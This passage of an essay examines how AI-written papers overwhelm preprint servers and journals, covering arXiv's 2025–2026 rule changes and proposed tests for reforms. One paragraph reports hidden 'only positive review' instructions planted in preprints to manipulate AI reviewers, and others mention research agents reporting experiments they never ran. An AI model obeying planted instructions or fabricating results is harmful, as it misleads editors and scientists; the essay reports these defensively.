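A useful survey would ask a random sample of people the same questions about named fringe claims every year, and ask how they use chatbots. Following the same people over time would be better, because it could show whether heavy users changed their minds more than others or already held unusual beliefs when they started using chatbots. The survey would also have to be large. If 2% of adults believed a claim one year and 2.5% the next, researchers would need about 14,000 people in each survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the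 rise.

Surveys that ask about named claims would miss people like Brooks, whose theory was new. Such people could be too rare for any survey to find and still be a serious burden on scientists. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's users at over 800 million a week. If one in 100,000 of them came to believe in a false discovery of their own, there would be over 8,000 such people. If each sent one paper to arXiv in the same month, their papers would be equal to almost a third of its monthly record of 26,000 submissions.

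A randomized trial could show whether chatbots cause such beliefs. Researchers could recruit people who already want to discuss an idea of their own, then give half a chatbot that behaves as usual and the other half one that must raise the best objection in each reply. Months later, they could ask both groups what they believe. They would have to watch for distress and stop if the conversations went the way Brooks's did.

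AI companies already hold the most relevant records, but they decide what to publish. Santa Clara University quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied Brooks's chats in full, warning that companies are more inclined to publish material "that reflect[s] positively upon the company". Moore and colleagues want the companies to share anonymized records with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Without these cases, researchers could not tell how many people briefly consider a grand theory and then drop it.

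To help measure whether AI amplifies fringe science, preprint servers could count authors as well as papers. If 50 new papers on one theory come from two people, AI has probably made those two more productive. If they come from 50 people, the server's staff could ask each of them when they first took up the theory and whether they had already discussed it with a chatbot.

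## How preprint servers, journals and conferences can adapt

Gatekeepers such as preprint servers, journals and conferences decide what enters the scientific record. Few can spend two hours on every paper, because they rely mostly on volunteers and the number of papers is growing quickly. arXiv changed its rules four times between October 2025 and October 2026, and its experience shows how much a rule can do when nobody has time to read closely.

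### Forty thousand papers a month

Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, then nearly doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Avasthi (2026) notes that submissions to the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between September 2024 and September 2026, while submissions to other categories doubled.

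arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, describes the usual procedure in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026). If an established author's earlier papers went through without trouble, the next one usually does too, while new authors get a closer look. Most of the time a moderator glances at the title and abstract, and only a small fraction of papers need more checking. Ginsparg told Singh that such a glance no longer works on machine-written papers.

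The table shows what each new rule tests, with an example of each kind of mistake it allows.

| Rule | What it tests | An unsound paper that gets through | A sound paper that suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior peer review for computer science surveys and position papers (October 2025) | Content, as other people's reviewers judge it | A worthless survey with a small experiment added | A timely argument that a journal takes a year to review |
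| Endorsement for newcomers (January 2026) | Identity | A paper that a professor's research agent wrote and nobody read | An outsider's first paper |
| A year's suspension for unchecked AI output (May 2026) | Care | A paper with real references and invented results | The next paper by a co-author who trusted a careless colleague |
| Two submissions a month (October 2026) | Nothing in the paper; it replaces the limit that effort used to set | Any two a month | The third paper that a laboratory finishes in October |

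### Surveys that somebody else has reviewed

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that it would accept computer science surveys and position papers only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. arXiv complained that AI had brought a flood of papers that were "little more than annotated bibliographies", 404 Media reported. According to The Decoder, authors have to send proof of acceptance, and arXiv will probably reject a paper without it.

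A survey suits a language model because it needs no experiment and no new result. Under the rule, moderators no longer have to judge surveys, but reviewers elsewhere do, and they are also short of time. The rule also delays honest authors. The Stanford Digital Repository told the university's computer scientists that they could post such papers there instead and get a permanent identifier immediately, but authors without a university have fewer alternatives.

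SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, went further. From November 2025 it turned away papers about AI models for about three months, whatever their quality, although it still considered some empirical research on AI in society. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that the pause eased the pressure on moderators and gave the server time to write an AI policy. Moderators can easily check a paper's topic, but they can't tell from it whether the research is sound, so a ban on a topic makes sense only as a short-term measure.

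### Somebody to vouch for a newcomer

Until January 2026, an email address from a university or research institution was enough for a first submission to arXiv, so the chatbot that advised Ginsparg's son to register with one gave useful advice. Since 21 January, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Ralph Wijers, then chair of arXiv's editorial council, said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish (Library Learning Space, 2026).

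arXiv's page on *Math Endorsement* explains that endorsement verifies that contributors belong to the scientific community. A mathematician may get it automatically by having an institutional address and claiming authorship of a paper that a co-author submitted. Endorsers vouch for a person and do not have to check the paper. That makes endorsement weak evidence about any single result, but arXiv's other rules depend on it. A suspension or a monthly limit means little to someone who can open another account under a new name.

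Endorsement does not screen established authors, whose papers arXiv mostly takes on trust. They earned that trust with papers they wrote themselves, and those papers are a poorer guide to what their research agents produce.

An outsider seeking an endorsement has to persuade a stranger to reply. Ramanujan wrote to two other Cambridge mathematicians without success before Hardy took his letter seriously. Endorsers now receive requests from many people with polished, machine-written papers, and the easiest response is to ignore every request.

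### A year's suspension

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a language model's output without checking it. arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" before it imposes the ban. Dietterich's examples, reported by 404 Media, include hallucinated references and remarks the model left behind, such as a note to fill in a table with the real numbers. He argued that if a submission contains such evidence, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

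His inference is reasonable, because hardly anyone who had read the paper would have left the note in. But a paper without such a note may be no better, since an author can find and delete one in seconds. The rule also misses research agents that cite real works but report experiments they never ran, because a moderator would need the logs to prove it.

According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv applies the rule by using a detection algorithm to identify suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about papers it missed. Dietterich had said that authors returning from a ban would need peer review before submitting later papers. But in July, Sigurðsson said that arXiv asks for this only in some cases and typically lifts the requirement after three peer-reviewed papers. Some scholars consider a one-year ban too harsh for a first offence, while TNW calls it a modest penalty for serious misconduct.

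Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he cites a study by Zhao, Ginsparg and others that found nearly 150,000 hallucinated references in papers from four preprint servers in 2025. The study estimates that thousands of manuscripts with such references will appear on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals, and if they pursue only a few, the ban will deter hardly anyone.

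If arXiv suspends one offender in 50 for a year, offenders lose an average of about a week each (365 ÷ 50 days). A producer of AI slop who posts two papers a month would lose about half a paper. A scientist with a reputation has much more to lose, so the ban probably does more to make careful people check their references than to stop the people who cause most of the trouble. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin is more hopeful. She welcomes the ban because science has plenty of rules and few ways to enforce them, and she thinks it will mainly affect paper mills.

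arXiv holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to appear on the paper. The Decoder reports a fear that people could abuse the rule by falsely listing someone as a co-author. Sigurðsson calls this major misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the submitter's institution. There have already been cases in which strangers named an entire scientific collaboration as an author without telling it. arXiv could prevent most of these by asking every listed author to confirm by email before it posts the paper.

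Sigurðsson adds that tools for detecting AI output don't stay useful for long, because the AI systems change and users react to arXiv's measures. Searches for AI remarks left in papers will find fewer each year. Because a cited work either exists or doesn't, looking up references should stay useful for longer.

### Two submissions a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit up to two new papers per calendar month and have at most three active submissions at once. According to Gault (2026), moderators could already limit individual submitters at their discretion, but the new rule applies to everyone. Boboris says that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and that nobody now knows what that limit is. She calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv works out best practice for authors who use AI and improves its moderation tools.

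Dietterich says a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait for days or weeks. arXiv also complains of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who cut one study into several papers.

Under arXiv's cap of two papers a month, one submitter would need 30 years to post the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released on a single day. OpenAI put them in its own repository instead. The cap therefore protects arXiv's moderators, but it cannot reduce the amount of machine-written research that scientists have to deal with.

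It is also easy to avoid, because arXiv counts each paper only against the person who submits it. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different members submit their papers. Avasthi points out that a paper mill can do the same.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October. That is about 4% more than in September, or 1% more per day, since October has an extra day. One month's total is poor evidence of whether the cap worked. Suppose 1,000 people had each been submitting six papers a month. The cap would prevent at most 4,000 of about 40,000 submissions, or 10%, and only 5% if co-authors submitted half of those papers instead. Monthly submissions first passed 30,000 in March, so they had been growing by about 5% a month, enough to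 hide a 5% fall.

The hours moderators spend on the most prolific submitters would be a better measure of the limit's effect, since the limit is supposed to share those hours out fairly. arXiv could also raise the limit to four for a random half of its established submitters and compare the share of papers its moderators reject from each half. If the rates were the same, the lower limit would be keeping out good papers at the same rate as bad ones.

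### The objection that volunteers' time now limits science

Avasthi, an advocate of open science, wrote a critique of the cap by having Claude organize her notes into a draft, which she then revised. She objects that volunteers' available time now determines how much science enters the record each month. Scientists who use AI tools and laboratory automation can get from a question to a result in days. She considers their work human science because people still choose the questions and judge the results.

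She also thinks the cap affects the wrong people. A paper mill can rotate its submitters, but a laboratory with three papers from two years' work has to hold one back, and so does a student posting thesis chapters. Rejected papers count towards the limit but papers withdrawn before announcement don't, so an author who leaves an unusual paper for a moderator to judge risks half of the month's allowance.

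arXiv has no good answer on the choice of target. If a small group causes most of the trouble, it could apply the limit only to people whose papers it has recently rejected. A new submitter could start with two papers a month and earn a higher limit as moderators accept them. Such a rule would take more work to run than a single number, which may be why arXiv chose the simpler one in an emergency.

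Avasthi's larger claim goes too far, since arXiv limits only what it reads and hosts. Scientists can post a third paper on another server or wait until the next month. But Richardson observes that in fields such as computer science, having a paper on arXiv can itself confer status, so scientists who post elsewhere may lose readers.

Avasthi is also right to question arXiv's advice to send work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared", since a language model can polish a paper in minutes. She would rather let scientists share a single figure with its data, a failed experiment or an analysis that led nowhere. A moderator could check some of these more easily than a finished paper, but there would be far more of them, so her plan depends on software to do the first check.

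### What journals and conferences ask of authors

Journals and conferences have more people to read each paper, but their submissions are growing too. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) mentions one journal whose submissions have risen 42% since ChatGPT's launch. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Quality Over Quantity* (2026) argues for stronger checks before papers reach reviewers. It says AI has multiplied existing problems, and cites a study suggesting that almost 10% of cancer papers from the past 25 years, about 260,000, seem to be fabricated. Most of those papers appeared before ChatGPT, so rules aimed only at AI would not have stopped them.

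Disclosure is the easiest rule to adopt. Journals that follow the ICMJE recommendations ask authors to describe how they used AI, and arXiv permits AI use on the same condition. But editors usually can't verify the answer, and authors who expect honesty to count against them have a reason to say nothing. Some reviewers used language models even under ICML's ban. Disclosure gives editors useful information only if authors aren't penalized for answering honestly.

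Several journals from the publisher Frontiers refuse papers that only analyse public databases unless the authors validate the result, for example on an independent group of patients. This rule tests a paper's content because it requires evidence beyond the data that suggested the claim. It would stop many of the formulaic papers on American health data, but also honest exploratory work by people who cannot get a second dataset. Editors could instead post such exploratory results as untested ideas. They could also search for earlier papers on the same exposure and disease, which would have caught the sixth paper linking one lifestyle score to kidney disease.

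Some conferences limit how many papers one author may submit. Unlike arXiv, they often count a paper against every author, which makes the limit harder to avoid but can punish the wrong person. Suppose the limit is 10 papers and a professor's name is on 12. If the organizers reject two, the professor loses a sixth of her papers, but a student coauthor may lose his only one. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao, 2025) proposes a mathematical method for choosing which papers to reject, and reports that it is more equitable than existing methods, including the one the computer vision conference CVPR used in 2025. A simpler remedy is to make the professor choose her 10 papers before the deadline, although she may still drop the student's paper.

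A fee also limits volume. The AI conference IJCAI-ECAI 2026 charged $100 per submission and used the money to support reviewing. It exempted papers whose authors had no other submission, which protects a newcomer with one paper. But the fee may still exclude a researcher in a poor country who has two good papers, while a well-funded producer of slop can afford it.

Reviewers and the AI systems that help them also need rules. According to The Decoder, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 arXiv preprints, such as "only positive review", which were meant to manipulate AI reviewers. A conference can use software to remove hidden text before a model reads the paper. It should also report any such instruction to the editor, because an author does not write one by accident.

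### Six proposals and how to test them

Many reformers want preprint servers, journals and conferences to rely more on checks that work regardless of who wrote a paper. According to ScienceAlert, the answer to AI slop may involve more AI, and Avasthi wants software to test whether a paper's statistics follow from the deposited data. AI reviewers are already good at checking arithmetic but worse at judging a paper's importance.

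#### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification has the best evidence behind it, because the Lean community certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after he released it. But the Lean code in OpenAI's release did not always prove a paper's main result, so a person still has to check that the Lean statement matches the paper's claim. arXiv could offer faster moderation for papers with Lean files. Software would compile the proof, list its axioms and show the moderator the final statement next to the abstract. If arXiv randomly assigned half of eligible papers to this process, it could compare moderation time and the number of errors readers later found in each half.

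Verified proofs will not reduce the number of papers. *No. 028* (Torres, 2026) links to a warning that the next mathematical paper mills will produce correct proofs. Sigurðsson likewise expects many papers that are correct "but that nobody cares about". A preprint server could store these in a searchable database and announce only those that a mathematician has recommended.

#### Deposited code and logs

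Avasthi would give faster treatment to submissions whose claims link to raw data, code and a record of what the AI tools did. Honest researchers produce these records anyway, and she thinks faking them at scale is much harder. The experiment by Luo and colleagues partly supports her, because a model was better at judging studies when it had the logs and code. But the agents in that experiment had no reason to hide anything, and once a server rewards convincing logs, people will ask their agents to produce them.

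To test fairly whether records help moderators spot unsound papers, researchers could pay one team to produce sound papers and another to produce unsound ones with the most convincing fake records it can make. They could then compare how often moderators tell the papers apart with and without the records. The trial should also count honest authors who drop out because they can't share patients' data or a company's code.

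#### Random audits

A random audit gives a few papers a close examination instead of giving all of them a glance. If arXiv audited 2% of 40,000 papers a month and spent two hours on each, it would need 1,600 hours, or about ten full-time staff. Someone who submitted 24 papers in a year would face a chance of

1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.38

or 38%, of at least one audit, compared with 2% for someone who submitted one. Audits therefore fall mainly on prolific authors without limiting what anyone may submit.

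The audits would also estimate the share of submissions that are unsound, a figure every other reform depends on. If 30% of the 800 audited papers failed, the true share would probably lie between 27% and 33%. To test whether audits deter bad work, arXiv could announce them to a random half of submitters, audit both halves equally and compare the results.

#### Graded labels

Greg Morrisett, a member of arXiv's board, told FQxI that people often cite an arXiv paper and "take it as gospel" although nobody has reviewed it. A single warning that a paper is unreviewed doesn't distinguish a verified theorem from a cosmological theory written by a chatbot. Preprint servers could add more specific labels, such as "references found", "code runs" or "proof verified in Lean", with the date of each check.

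Readers may wrongly take a "code runs" label to mean that the result is true. In the Parkinson's example, the code ran and printed 96%, but the claim failed on new speakers. A trial could show people the same preprint with different labels and ask how likely its main claim is to be true and what they would do about it. The labels help if they lower readers' trust in papers with false claims without lowering it in good ones.

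#### Separate venues for AI-written papers

Agents4Science showed that some authors will use a venue for AI-written work. A separate venue can require logs and use AI reviewers without imposing either on everyone else. But it is unclear which papers belong there, because AI autonomy is a matter of degree. If papers in the separate venue have lower status, authors will conceal their use of AI so they can publish elsewhere. The preprint server viXra has a similar problem, since many scientists ignore everything on it.

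A server could test this by offering a random half of its submitters a section for AI-written papers with quick review, while the other half saw only the usual form. If more people in the first half disclosed heavy AI use, the section would be encouraging honesty. If hardly anyone chose it, or if readers avoided it, the server could close it with little loss.

#### Paid moderation

AI slop exhausts volunteers and, according to engrXiv, also costs money for hosting and identifiers. If arXiv paid moderators to spend ten minutes on each of September's 40,363 submissions, the work would take about 6,700 hours, or 42 full-time moderators. At $50 an hour, that would cost roughly $336,000 a month, or a little over $8 a paper, while journals often charge authors hundreds of times as much to publish one.

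arXiv could test paying moderators in a few categories while keeping volunteers in similar ones. Pay alone would not make moderators better judges, and specialists may not want the job. arXiv could also give both groups some papers that experts had already assessed, to measure errors as well as speed. If paid moderators were faster but rejected more sound papers, the money would be better spent on audits.

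### Openness to outsiders and the time of reviewers

Any check that protects moderators' time also keeps out some people whose work deserves to be read. engrXiv admits that its closer scrutiny of papers that look AI-generated will delay posting and catch some legitimate work. Price (2025), in *AI Content is Tainting Preprints*, quotes a *Nature* report that many preprint services are non-profits that exist to make sharing easier, and that screening takes resources and slows them down.

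Requiring endorsement saves moderators time but excludes some sound papers. Suppose 2,000 newcomers each submit a paper in one month, and 200 of the papers are sound. If 150 newcomers with sound papers and 300 with unsound ones find an endorser, moderators have 1,550 fewer papers to read. At ten minutes per paper, they save about 258 hours and lose 50 sound papers, or about five hours saved for each sound paper lost. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else they would do with the time. If they would otherwise fall weeks behind, everyone's papers would be delayed, including those of other newcomers.

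The real figures could be much better or worse than those in the example, and arXiv cannot learn them from the papers it posts, because it never sees the ones that endorsement keeps out. It could estimate them with a lottery. Each month it would draw 100 papers from newcomers who had no endorser and mix them in with the ordinary submissions, without telling moderators which they were. Checking them would take moderators about 17 hours a month. If the example's figures were right, about three papers in each draw would be sound, or nearly 40 of the 1,200 drawn in a year.

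If almost none turned up in the lottery, arXiv would have better reason to keep the rule. If many did, arXiv could let newcomers qualify in other ways, such as by submitting a proof that compiles, or data and code that reproduce the main result. Checking these would take moderators some time, but an outsider could provide them without knowing anyone in the field.
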